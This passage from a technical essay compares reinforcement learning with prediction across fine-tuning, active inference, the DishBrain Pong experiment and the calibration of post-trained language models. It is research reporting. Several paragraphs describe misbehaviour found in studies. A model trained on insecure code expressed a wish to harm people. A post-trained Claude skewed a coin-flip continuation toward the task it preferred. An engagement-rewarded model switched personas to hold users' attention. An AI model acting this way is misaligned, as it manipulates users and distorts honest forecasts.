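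Qin and Springenberg correct the old data by giving more weight to samples that have become more probable. In the example, the correct answer would count 50 times as much at p = 0.5, which restores the incentive RL would have given. Very large weights make training noisy, so they limit the weights, which makes training more stable but the approximation less accurate. A model trained this way solved 66.7% of the 2024 AIME problems (20 out of 30) and did better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that a related method, which weights the loss by token probabilities, also gives a tighter bound on the RL objective but is unstable on some tasks.

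So the claim in Qin and Springenberg's title holds in a limited sense. Fine-tuning on filtered samples starts in the same direction as RL but gradually diverges from it if the dataset is fixed. Fresh samples tighten the bound again, and the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* draws them for every update. According to *Agent Q*, filtered fine-tuning without such refinements has tended to do worse than standard RL at generating text, especially on reasoning tasks, and the paper's own experiments had similar results.

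Developers also combine supervised fine-tuning with RL. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, fine-tunes a model on episodes that a checker has verified and adds new ones in each round. Every round starts from the same original model to prevent errors from accumulating, though the labels still change as the dataset grows. When fine-tuning stops improving the model, training switches to RL, with rewards based directly on whether the agent completed its task.

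## Predictive processing: action as making a prediction come true

Control as inference starts with a reward and converts it into a distribution for the policy to match. Some neuroscientists start with the distribution and leave out the reward. They propose that an animal predicts it will be fed, warm and safe, and then acts to make the prediction come true. If they are right, choosing an action is a form of prediction, and a reward is just an outcome the animal strongly expects.

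### Changing the belief or changing the world

The account grew out of predictive processing, a theory of perception. In this theory, as the Alignment Forum's *predictive processing* entry defines it, the brain keeps a model of its surroundings, uses the model to predict sensory input, and revises the model when the input differs from the prediction.

Suppose someone expects a cup to weigh 300 grams, but when they lift it, it feels like 400. Their estimate should move toward 400 by an amount that depends on the precision of the expectation and of the sensation, where precision is one divided by variance. If the two are equally precise, the estimate moves halfway, to 350. If the sensation is four times as precise, the estimate moves four fifths of the way, to 380. This is the update rule from value learning, with the sensation as the target and the precisions setting the step size.

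Expectations also help when the senses are ambiguous. Chris Thornton asked how a brain could infer the causes of sensory input that fits several causes equally well. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, the theory's main architect, answered in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved* (2010) that the brain uses prior beliefs to choose between them.

Friston's theory measures the mismatch between model and senses by a quantity called variational free energy. For a belief Q about the state s of the world, and an observation o, it is

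F = KL(Q(s), P(s | o)) − log P(o)

The first term measures how far the belief is from the one Bayes' rule gives. The rest is the surprise of the observation, which is the log-loss of the model's prediction.

Suppose an animal receives an "empty" signal from its stomach. Before it arrived, the animal's model gave a 90% chance that the animal was fed and a 10% chance that it was hungry. The stomach sends this signal 80% of the time when the animal is hungry and 10% of the time when it is fed, so the model gave the signal a probability of 17%.

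1. If the animal goes on believing that it is 90% likely to be fed, the free energy is 2.09.
2. If it revises its belief by Bayes' rule, to a 47% chance of being hungry, the free energy falls to 1.77. This is the surprise of the signal, and no change of belief can lower it further.
3. If it eats, and the signal changes to "full", the free energy falls to 0.19 once its belief has caught up.

Active inference extends predictive processing to include action. Perception and action then serve closely related goals, since both reduce the mismatch between the model's predictions and sensory input.

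But the prediction must stay at 90% whatever the animal observes. An animal that has found no food for three days has good evidence that it will be hungry tomorrow. If its model learned from that evidence, the animal would come to expect hunger. The "empty" signal would stop being surprising, and the animal would have less and less reason to eat. The fixed 90% is therefore a preference expressed as a probability.

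### A preference in place of a reward

To choose between plans, the agent has to score observations that it hasn't made yet. The usual score is expected free energy, and the agent prefers the plan with the lowest score. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, write it as

G = KL(Q, C) + E[H(o | s)]

Here Q is the distribution of future states that the agent predicts under the plan, and C is the distribution it prefers, which replaces the reward. The KL term, called risk, is zero when Q and C are the same. The other term, called ambiguity, is the average uncertainty about what the agent will observe in each state the plan leads to. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when only one observation is possible.

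Suppose the agent prefers to be fed with probability 0.9 and hungry with probability 0.1, and that it can always tell which it is, so there is no ambiguity. One plan leaves it fed 90% of the time, and the other always feeds it. The table compares each plan's risk with the score it would get from an agent that maximised average reward, with log C as the reward.

| Plan | Risk (lower is better) | Average log-preference (higher is better) |
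|---|---|---|
| Fed 90%, hungry 10% | 0 | −0.325 |
| Always fed | 0.105 | −0.105 |

The active-inference agent chooses a plan that leaves it hungry some of the time, while the reward maximiser chooses the certain meal. They differ because risk is the average surprise of the outcomes under C minus their entropy. The mixed plan has an average surprise of 0.325 and an entropy of 0.325, so its risk is zero. The certain meal has a lower average surprise, 0.105, but no entropy, so its risk is 0.105. Log-loss and expected reward differ in the same way, with labels in place of the agent's outcomes.

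Ambiguity can change which plan is best. Suppose the stomach signal is reliable when the agent is fed but no better than a coin toss when it is hungry. Hunger then has an ambiguity of ln 2, or 0.69, which adds 0.07 to the score of the mixed plan. The mixed plan is still better than the certain meal. But if the agent could choose any odds, the best plan would now leave it hungry about 5% of the time instead of 10%, because hunger is hard to recognise.

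### When matching and maximising agree

A designer who wants the certain meal can sharpen the preference. Da Costa and colleagues build C from a reward R by the formula

C(s) = exp(κR(s)) / (the sum of the same quantity over all states)

where κ (they write β) measures how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. It does the work of 1/β in the KL penalty. With a reward of 1 for being fed and 0 for being hungry, a κ of 2.2 gives the preference in the example.

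| κ | Preferred share of hunger | Risk of the mixed plan | Risk of always being fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 10% | 0 | 0.105 |
| 3.25 | 3.7% | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.18 | 0.007 |

The ranking of these two plans reverses when κ is about 3.25. An agent free to choose any odds would still choose a small chance of hunger at every finite κ. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinite κ, every plan that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. If several plans earn the same reward, the agent picks the one that leaves its future states most uncertain. If the states are hard to observe, it also weighs how informative its observations will be. They describe the preference for uncertain future states as keeping options open. This overstates the agent's control, because entropy also rises when chance, not the agent, decides between the possible states.

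The proof assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world, knows which states are rewarding, and infers its current state exactly. Even then, the standard version of active inference scores fixed sequences of actions, so it gives the best action only when the agent plans one step ahead.

Suppose a door on the left leads at random to one of two rooms. Food is always on the left side of one room and always on the right side of the other, and the agent can see which room it has entered. A door on the right leads to a room where any action finds food 80% of the time. An agent that planned to look before choosing a side would go through the left door and always eat. The standard scheme compares fixed sequences of actions instead. "Left door, then reach left" and "left door, then reach right" each find food only half the time, so an agent using it takes the right door and finds food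 80% of the time.

A newer version, called sophisticated inference, works backwards from the last step. It scores each action assuming that the agent will respond to whatever state it reaches, so it takes the left door. Da Costa and colleagues prove that sophisticated inference maximises reward over any finite number of steps in the same limit, because its calculation becomes backward induction, a standard method of planning for reward. They expect it to do far better than the standard scheme on most such tasks, though working versions infer states only approximately.

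Active inference can reproduce reward maximisation, but only if its preference distribution, C, assigns zero probability to every outcome except the best. Such a distribution hardly resembles a forecast of the animal's life.

### What an unbiased model leaves out

Control as inference and active inference both write goals as probabilities, but in different parts of the formalism. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) sets out both in the same notation. Control as inference keeps goals out of the agent's model of the world and adds an artificial variable that records whether each step was optimal. Active inference has no such variable and instead biases the model itself, so that the agent expects to observe what it prefers.

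Millidge and colleagues find that active inference and control as inference can have exactly the same objective. This happens in a world whose state the agent can see, if the designer tilts the probability of each observation given the state instead of the overall probability of the observation. They also show that in such a world ordinary active inference is equivalent to KL control, in which an agent minimises the divergence of its behaviour from a target. The penalised training of a language model on single replies fits this pattern, because the reply is both the action and the outcome, which leaves no ambiguity. Minimising risk with the target distribution as C would produce the same policy.

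The difference appears when the agent can't see everything. Expected free energy can also be split into two quantities that the agent tries to increase: how well the observations fit its preferences, and how much it expects to learn from them about the state of the world. Suppose food is behind one of two doors, with equal probability, and a sign shows which. Reading the sign removes ln 2, or about 0.69, of uncertainty, so an active-inference agent values reading it by that amount even before opening a door. According to Millidge and colleagues, control as inference has no term for this gain in information and explores only by acting somewhat at random.

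A reward maximiser that plans far enough ahead would read the sign too, because reading it leads to more food. But an active-inference agent would read it even if both doors hid the same meal, because its objective includes a term that rewards information whether or not the agent can use it.

In O'Donoghue and colleagues' problem, an unknown action is worth either +2 or −2, and the best known action is worth 1. For an active-inference agent that looks one step ahead, the unknown action scores 0 for its average reward plus 0.69 for the information, and the best known action scores κ. The agent rightly tries the unknown action at once if κ is 0.5, but not if κ is 1. With κ at 0.5, it would also try an unknown action worth either +0.5 or −0.5, although neither result could beat the 1 it can already get. An agent that planned further ahead would also count later rewards, so it would undervalue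 the +2 or −2 action less, but its information bonus would still depend only on how much uncertainty the action removes.

The same bonus applies to learning how often an action is rewarded. Da Costa and colleagues treat reward as an observation and have the agent count its observations. If the counts are 1 reward and 1 failure for one lever, and 50 of each for another, both levers have an estimated reward rate of 0.5. One more reward raises the first estimate to 0.67 but the second only to 0.505, so the agent has more to learn from the first lever. Many RL methods get similar behaviour by adding a bonus for unfamiliar actions. Da Costa and colleagues consider it an advantage of active inference that the bonus does not have to be added separately.

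That advantage depends on choosing expected free energy as the score, and Millidge and colleagues note that active inference is compatible with other scores. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) summarises another paper by Millidge and others, which traced the origin of expected free energy and proposed an alternative that they considered "more principled". The curiosity of an active-inference agent therefore depends on the theorist's choice of score, and someone can accept predictive processing as a theory of perception without making that choice.

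### The dark room

*Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* reports an objection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith to the idea that animals act only to reduce surprise. He argues that staying in a dark, quiet room would smooth out an animal's experience but is a biological dead end, so perception and action must be for something more than reducing surprise.

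The usual reply is that surprise is relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable an animal's states are from how surprising they are on average, given what the animal expects. Some of these expectations are innate, such as an aversion to low blood sugar or dehydration. Most animals would therefore find being shut in a dark room highly surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives the same answer in terms of preferences, and adds that a bat might well expect to spend long periods in the dark.

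Suppose an animal's model gives a dark room a probability of 1% and divides the other 99% equally among ten ordinary places. If the animal stays in the room, its sensory input stays the same all day, but each moment has a surprise of −ln 0.01, or 4.6. If it wanders among the ten places, it never knows which comes next, but each has a surprise of only 2.3. The difference in risk is larger, 4.6 for staying in the room and 0.01 for wandering, because variety also lowers risk.

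This answers the objection as Godfrey-Smith stated it, but only if the model keeps assigning the room a probability of 1%. An animal born in the dark whose expectations all came from experience would learn to expect darkness, and by this reasoning it should be content to stay there. Some expectations must therefore resist learning, and natural selection is the obvious source for them. In RL terms, evolution would then have supplied the reward function. The list of innate expectations now has to explain why animals look for food and light, and someone still has to write that list for each species. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes Friston and colleagues as accepting this and calling the task of working out the principle in each area of application "the real challenge ahead".

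An expectation of daylight doesn't explain curiosity either, since a bright, empty room would satisfy it. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats curiosity as a separate question. The information term in expected free energy gives one answer, because an agent can learn nothing more from a room it knows completely. The term also doesn't make the agent stare at a screen of random static, since static is unpredictable but carries no information about the state of the world.

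### Predictions that experience mustn't correct

People usually distinguish beliefs from desires by what should happen when they don't fit the world. Someone who finds no milk in the fridge should give up the belief that there is some, but if they want milk there, they should go and buy it. Active inference describes both beliefs and desires as predictions, and critics object that this leaves out what distinguishes a desire from a belief.

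The formula for expected free energy supports the critics to some extent. A hungry animal that has to choose between a river where it finds food 10% of the time and a forest where it finds food 60% of the time needs accurate estimates of both. If its certainty that it will be fed overrode those estimates, it would have no reason to prefer the forest. The formula uses one distribution, Q, for the forecast under each plan, which the agent learns from experience, and a separate distribution, C, for the preference, which it doesn't learn. Beliefs and desires are then both probability distributions, but the agent uses them in the two different ways that common sense describes.

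Supporters can reply that a common format is useful because it lets one calculation weigh a meal against a piece of information. They also don't deny that preferences add something. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* compares free energy with and without preferences. Without them, the minimum is the most accurate picture of the world, which suits a laboratory task such as judging which way a cloud of dots is drifting, where the participant doesn't care about the direction. When preferences are included, the minimum also depends on what is good for the agent.

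Millidge and colleagues describe a bolder version, in which goals really do bias perception and the bias helps the animal act. This version fits with theories of the mind that treat perceiving and acting as one continuous process. It is also testable, because a hungry animal whose goals bias its model should overestimate its chances of finding food, while an animal with an unbiased model and a separate goal should not. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a model that encodes goals in its predictions of observations has less freedom to represent the observations accurately.

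Desire therefore reduces to a probability distribution, C, which is a weaker result than reducing it to a forecast. The newspaper in the bank-run example also influenced what it predicted, but ordinary training moved its forecast towards the observed outcomes, whereas C stays fixed and the outcomes move towards it.

### What could count against it

Da Costa and colleagues observe that a log-preference can serve as a reward, and a reward as a log-preference. Any reward function can therefore be written as a preference distribution C, and a researcher who chooses C after watching an animal can fit almost any behaviour. For example, the researcher can say that the animal expected darkness if it stays in the dark, or light if it leaves. Researchers using RL can likewise invent a reward for any behaviour. Both theories explain little unless something other than the behaviour determines the reward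 or the preference.

The equivalence also has a limit, because an agent that minimises risk can strictly prefer a mixture of two outcomes to either one for certain, while an agent that maximises reward never can. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so the value of a mixture always lies between the values of its two outcomes. In the example, being fed for certain has a risk of 0.105 and being hungry for certain has a risk of 2.30, but the 90–10 mixture has a risk of 0. The risk-minimising agent prefers some mixture under any C that gives both outcomes some probability, so a test wouldn't need to know the animal's exact preferences.

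Defenders of either theory could adjust it to fit an unfavorable result. The RL researcher could add a reward for variety, and the active-inference researcher could sharpen C until the best mixture was hard to distinguish from certainty. For such a test, researchers therefore need to fix the preferences in advance, for example by estimating them in one task and using them to predict choices in another.

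Da Costa and colleagues suggest comparing the theories on data from human choices. People explore, partly at random and partly to find information, and keep their options open, rather than simply taking the action that has earned the most reward so far. We would expect this if people minimise expected free energy. But as Da Costa and colleagues also say, exploring usually earns more reward in the long run, so the behaviour fits reward maximisation too. To tell the theories apart, we need cases where information can't increase reward, as with the sign in front of two identical meals.

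### Neurons that played Pong

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known experiment built on active inference. The researchers grew human and mouse neurons on chips covered with electrodes and connected them to a simple version of the arcade game Pong. They called the system DishBrain. Friston co-wrote the paper, and its lead author works at Cortical Labs, the company that developed DishBrain.

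Eight electrodes conveyed the game to the cells. The location of the stimulation indicated the ball's height, and its rate, between 4 and 40 pulses a second, carried further information about the ball's position. Activity in one part of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down. The cells received nothing that obviously resembled a reward. When the paddle hit the ball, every electrode delivered the same burst, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction.

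Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to make their input predictable, the cultures should learn to hit the ball. In 399 sessions, they compared the first five minutes of play with the next 15. The controls were chips with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the game, and a simulated paddle driven by random noise.

Only the cultures that received information and feedback improved. Their rallies grew significantly longer, with a t statistic of 6.15 for mouse cells and 10.44 for human cells. In the last 15 minutes, both outperformed all the controls. If the human t statistic compares the two periods within each of 138 sessions, as its reported p-value suggests, the average gain was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the gains. Non-neural cells did not improve. The result did not come from moving the paddle more, since the noise-driven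 paddle moved most.

Some details make the result less impressive. In the first five minutes, the human cultures played worse than the mouse cultures, the empty chips and the random noise, so part of their gain was recovery from a bad start. Their advantage was also inconsistent on other measures. Late in the session, they had significantly more rallies of over three hits than the random noise, but not significantly more than the empty chips or the cultures without information. The 239 sessions with playing cultures came from only 20 cultures, so they provide less independent evidence than sessions from 239 different cultures would. The cultures also seemed to start again in each session, with no robust learning from one day to the next.

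A second experiment, which varied the feedback, bears more directly on the theory. One group of cultures received the usual stimulation. For a second group, silence replaced both kinds of burst, but the ball still restarted at random after a miss. A third group received no feedback, and after a miss the ball bounced back and the game went on. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved over time. In the later period, the cultures with silent feedback did worse than those with the usual feedback but better than those with none.

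The silent condition is a small version of the dark room. Silence is the easiest input to predict, so a culture that acted only to get quiet input might have been expected to learn to miss the ball. Kagan and colleagues point out that the ball restarted at random after a miss, which still made a miss less predictable than a hit. This explanation is reasonable, but their other measurements complicate it. They used the disorder of the cells' activity as a stand-in for surprise. As they had predicted, disorder fell during play and rose after the random bursts. But once they had adjusted for the amount of activity, it rose even higher after silent feedback, and the cultures in that group learned less. If surprise inside the culture drove the learning, the silent group should have learned more. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and call their results supportive but not conclusive.

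The paper also mentions a more ordinary explanation. Rapid stimulation can strengthen connections between neurons, so the burst after a hit may have reinforced whatever activity came before it, while the random stimulation after a miss disrupted it. The two signals differed in rate, length and arrangement as well as in predictability. An RL researcher could call the burst a reward and the random stimulation a punishment, and would predict the same improvement. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could use bursts of equal strength, rate and length after hits and misses, and vary only whether the pattern repeats.

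Most of the public argument was about terminology. Kagan and colleagues had described the cultures as sentient, by which they meant responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter with 30 authors, set out to explain why many scientists had reacted negatively to Kagan and colleagues' paper. An outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) had admired the work but described the behaviour as simple circuit responses, not science-fiction intelligence in a dish.

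*Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) replies to charges of overselling, unsupported terminology and missing citations. Kagan and colleagues denied that they had tried to create a sensation. They said they had used "sentience" in a deliberately modest technical sense, as the free-energy literature uses "surprise" and "belief", and noted that researchers had counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence. They accepted that their introduction had left out some earlier work, and proposed that future papers include glossaries. Under their definition, calling the cultures sentient adds little to saying that they adapted to feedback. The reply contains no new data, so it doesn't settle whether the cultures adapted to the predictability of the feedback or to something else about it.

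*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a later study of the same system, compares how much human and mouse cultures and deep RL programs learn from limited play. This comparison can show how quickly the neurons learn, but it can't show whether they learn by avoiding unpredictable input, because a fast learner might be following that rule or a different one.

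### An artificial player

Da Costa and colleagues cite several studies in which active-inference agents did as well as RL agents or better, especially when the environment kept changing. They also say it remains to be seen whether the approach can handle the more complex problems that RL already handles. Scoring many possible sequences of actions takes a lot of computing, and the agent must also learn a good model of its world.

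*AXIOM* (2025) describes an attempt to solve the second problem. The agent, AXIOM (Active eXpanding Inference with Object-centric Models), learns to play games from the images on the screen. One part of its model divides each image into objects and adds new ones when they appear. Another collects typical kinds of motion, such as falling, sliding and bouncing. A third learns how objects affect one another and how these interactions depend on the agent's actions and rewards. The agent updates its beliefs one frame at a time by approximate Bayesian inference.

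The developers compared their agent with RL agents on Gameworld 10k, a set of games they also designed, in which each agent gets 10,000 interactions to learn. An agent that starts out assuming that the world consists of objects that fall, slide and bounce has an advantage in games made of such objects, whatever its objective. A win over RL agents without those assumptions could therefore come from the agent's model of the world rather than from its use of active inference to choose actions. Isolating the effect of the objective would require running the same model on the same games twice, once minimising expected free energy and once maximising expected reward.

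## Whether a language model trained by reinforcement is still a predictor

Reinforcement learning doesn't change the form of a language model's output. The model still gives every possible next token a probability, and a separate program picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A list of probabilities looks like a forecast, which is one reason people continue to call chatbots next-token predictors.

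However, a forecast has to be about something. Suppose a model reads the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9. That could mean that 90% of writers would continue with "Canberra", that the answer has a 90% chance of being right, or that the model itself will say "Canberra" nine times in ten. Next-token training fits the probability to what writers wrote. Where such texts usually give the right answer, the probability is also a fair estimate of the chance of being right. It automatically matches the model's own behaviour, as long as the program samples from the probabilities unchanged. RL that rewards right answers no longer fits the probability to what writers wrote. It doesn't fit it to the chance of being right either, because expected reward doesn't favour calibration, so only the match with the model's own behaviour is still guaranteed.

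People who call a language model trained by reinforcement learning (RL) a predictor may be referring to its training objective, its output, or knowledge inside it that someone could use to predict the world. RL can change one of these without changing the others, and in much of the public argument people switch from one meaning to another.

### Prediction as a job

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Scott Alexander argues that the phrase "just a next-token predictor" confuses the process that shaped a system with what happens inside it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction and gave them learning algorithms, of which he considers predictive processing the most powerful. These algorithms shaped the brain by correcting its predictions of sensory input. But a person doing a sum is thinking about carrying the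 one, not about reproduction or the next sensation. In Alexander's comparison, AI companies correspond to evolution and next-token prediction corresponds to predictive processing.

His best example is a task that really is next-token prediction, in which Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that the model represents quantities such as the number of characters already in the line as positions along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the helix. Someone told only that Claude "predicts the next token" would not expect this mechanism.

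Alexander's argument succeeds against people who infer a crude mechanism from a simple objective, but he assumes that the objective is prediction. He mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model's scores serve as the reward, only when summarising an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper at the start. When he then explains how language models learn, he mentions only next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning adjusts the same weights as next-token training, so it belongs on the same level of his scheme.

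If we add reinforcement there, his point about mechanisms still holds, and it applies to reward as well. A model trained to earn reward needn't be working out how to earn it, just as a person doing sums needn't be thinking about having children. The comparison with brains may even become closer, since animals also seem to learn from reward. But his claim that people and language models are both predictors at the level of learning is then only partly true of either. In the terms of his title, the model has had two jobs, predicting text and earning reward, and both have shaped the system that replies to users.

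Dalvi writes out a standard RLHF objective with three terms: the reward model's score, a KL penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and ordinary log-loss on text. Only the log-loss trains prediction directly, though he allows that the penalty does so indirectly, since the earlier model learned by prediction. He also counts instruction tuning, in which a model learns from sample requests and replies, as prediction, because it uses the same loss on new data. He sees the reward term as a break from prediction because it turns each token into an action, comparable to a move in chess.

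This describes the objective correctly, although the reward and the penalty together define a target that one can read as a Bayesian update of the earlier model. Dalvi goes further and describes language models as agents that try to maximise the reward they perceive. That is a claim about what happens inside the model, and Alexander's objection applies to it as much as to "just a predictor". Dalvi ends with a safer description of a language model as a machine that outputs tokens and that developers can train to predict text, please people or write working code.

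### Predicting a character

Other writers accept that training changes the model's behaviour but hold that the model is still predicting. The idea goes back to Janus's September 2022 essay *Simulators*, which argued that a model trained on text is a simulator that can produce goal-directed characters without having their goals, just as the laws of physics govern people without wanting what people want. In one of the essay's examples, a user got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer and got a better one. On this view, the model had been continuing a different kind of text the first time.

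Alexander described how RL fits into this picture in an earlier essay, *Janus' Simulators*. He wrote that if developers punish the model for simulating bad characters, it ends up simulating only one character, the helpful Assistant.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, have since developed this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that next-token training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training, the later stages including RL, selects and refines the one called the Assistant. Formally, they treat each training example as evidence about the Assistant, which shifts weight toward hypotheses that predicted the output and away from those that predicted something else.

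This explains some otherwise odd results. A model trained to write insecure code also began to produce text expressing a desire to harm people. Code with hidden faults is evidence of a malicious author, and a malicious author would express such a desire. The effect disappears when users in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, because a helpful author would also write it on request. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct for part of the nineteenth century.

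The formal statement fits labels more easily than rewards. A label can give the model new information about the Assistant. In RL the model writes the reply itself, so the reply can be new evidence only when combined with its score. A positive advantage would then raise the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the reply, and a negative advantage would lower it. This is a natural extension, but the size of the update depends on the developer's choice of reward.

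Marks and colleagues also discuss a stricter view, that fine-tuning is roughly conditioning and the finished model still only predicts text. They consider this view somewhat too strong. In their most direct test of it, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin, then ask a harmless question about dice if it lands heads or request a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off at "it came up", and the model has to continue the user's words rather than reply to them.

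The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, half of them with heads and tails swapped, it systematically favoured the result that led to the task it tends to choose when given a choice. Before post-training, the model usually gave each side about 50%. If the coin is fair, the post-trained model is a much worse forecaster. Counting only heads and tails, its average log-loss in the 88%-to-1% example is 2.25, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each side 50%.

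Post-training works on the Assistant's replies, so the model's probabilities for the user's words could most easily have stayed forecasts. Yet post-training changed the model's prediction of a coin flip there. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or that the model has learned to predict stories in which events turn out in the Assistant's favor. Both explanations use the language of prediction, but under either one the model no longer predicts the text that people would have written.

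Other observations suggest more continuity between pretrained and post-trained models. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting of a chat, it treated the words as part of a computer file and continued the file instead of writing a poem, much as a model trained only to predict the next token would. Studies of models' internal representations have found that most representations carry over from the pretrained model, and in one study fewer than 1% were specific to the post-trained model.

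Marks and colleagues leave open whether all goal-directed behaviour in such a model comes from a character. RL can produce goal-directed behaviour without any text to imitate, as it has in chess and Go. In one of their examples, a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged, and the model learns to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. None of the characters needs to have the goal of engaging users. They think much more post-training could allow such mechanisms to develop, though they hadn't found their account any less useful for predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew considerably.

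### Calibration before and after

Calibration is one test of whether the output still forecasts anything. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 made the effect of post-training on calibration widely known. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) restates the finding that models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions after next-token training, and that instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration, even when accuracy improves.

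Calibration is harder to test on open-ended questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, had another model group them by meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They tested models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, before and after post-training, with answers of one word, one sentence or a chain of reasoning. Only the models with next-token training alone were reliably calibrated, and only when they answered in a word or a sentence.

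Nobody had trained the models to be calibrated about meanings, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that next-token training can produce this calibration because it rarely misses an easy way to reduce the loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of two-answer questions but gets only 60% right. Its average log-loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. To make this improvement, the model has to adjust its first token, so it must already be able to tell which answer it is likely to give. A model that reasons before answering usually can't tell, and its calibration suffers even without RL.

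RL is therefore not the only cause, and comparing finished models can't isolate its effect, because post-training also includes labelled examples. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) separates the two better by training the same models either on labels or with GRPO. GRPO raised accuracy more but left the models overconfident, while training on labels gave much better calibration, including on unfamiliar kinds of question. Part of the reason may be that RL had few replies with lower confidence to reward. When the researchers sampled 64 replies to each question, the models didn't express a wide range of confidence levels.

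*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tracked confidence in Qwen3-8B, which had already gone through post-training, as it was trained further with GRPO. On the 2024 AIME, with eight samples per problem, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The paper's measure of overconfidence, which counts the gap between confidence and accuracy only where confidence is higher, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already badly overconfident, and RL made its overconfidence moderately worse.

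*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracks Mistral and Llama models through next-token training, then training on labelled examples, training on preferences, and RL with checkable rewards. Probabilities became more concentrated at every stage, and the later stages multiplied the number of confident errors by up to 13.7. A multiple like that can make a rare error look common, and some of the change began with the labelled examples. Still, the results suggest that the problem isn't limited to one algorithm.

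Reward models may cause some of the damage to calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work finding that they often favour confident replies whether or not they are correct. It also cites evidence that post-trained models are better calibrated when they state their confidence in words than in their token probabilities. If so, the model has kept information about how likely it is to be wrong, but someone who reads only the token probabilities will miss part of it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer that appears as their own than in the identical answer from a user, although a forecast of whether an answer is right shouldn't depend on who gave it.

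Developers can also train the confidence a model states. Damani and colleagues did this with a single reward for the whole reply, with little loss of accuracy on HotpotQA. Ma and colleagues found that the same method noticeably reduced accuracy in mathematics, which they attribute to a conflict between rewarding correct answers and rewarding accurate confidence. In an overconfident model, correct replies also tend to be the more confident ones, so making them more common raises confidence further. Their derivation treats the model's accuracy as fixed, although higher accuracy would also narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. Their remedy is to reward the tokens of the answer for being correct and those of the confidence statement for matching the model's success rate, which makes the answer an action and the confidence statement a forecast. This reduced the average gap from 0.435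 in the original model to 0.128, with accuracy about as high as under GRPO.

### Fewer answers, close to home

Overconfidence often comes with a loss of variety. A pass/fail reward permits this loss without requiring it. If replies A and B are both correct, a policy that always gives A earns the full reward, but so does one that splits its probability between them. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim to prove that RL must cause the loss. They state that, without a term that rewards variety, every policy that maximises the reward gives all its probability to a single correct reply. The push towards one reply comes from the update, which strengthens common replies faster than rare ones, as Sinha and colleagues had argued.

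There are signs of such narrowing in practice. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares Llama 2 before and after RLHF on questions phrased in several ways. Phrasing accounted for a larger share of the variation in answers after RLHF. This would be expected if the model gave nearly the same answer every time to one wording and a different answer to another, though the researchers interpret it as a sign that post-training overfitted the model to particular wordings.

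A model can lose variety without moving far from where it started. Suppose it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and A and B are both correct. These are some policies that never give the wrong answer, with their KL divergence from the starting model:

| Policy | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|
| A 29%, B 71% | 0.36 |
| Always B | 0.69 |
| Always A | 1.61 |

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own samples, so the model tends to end up somewhere between the first two rows. Training on labels makes the model match the labels. If the person who wrote them always chose A, the model moves more than twice as far as it would to reach "always B".

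Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found this pattern in language models and in models that control robots. RL and training on labels reached similar performance on a new task, but RL preserved more of what the models could already do. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an R² of 0.96 for this relationship, which means divergence accounted for nearly all of the variation in forgetting across the methods tested.

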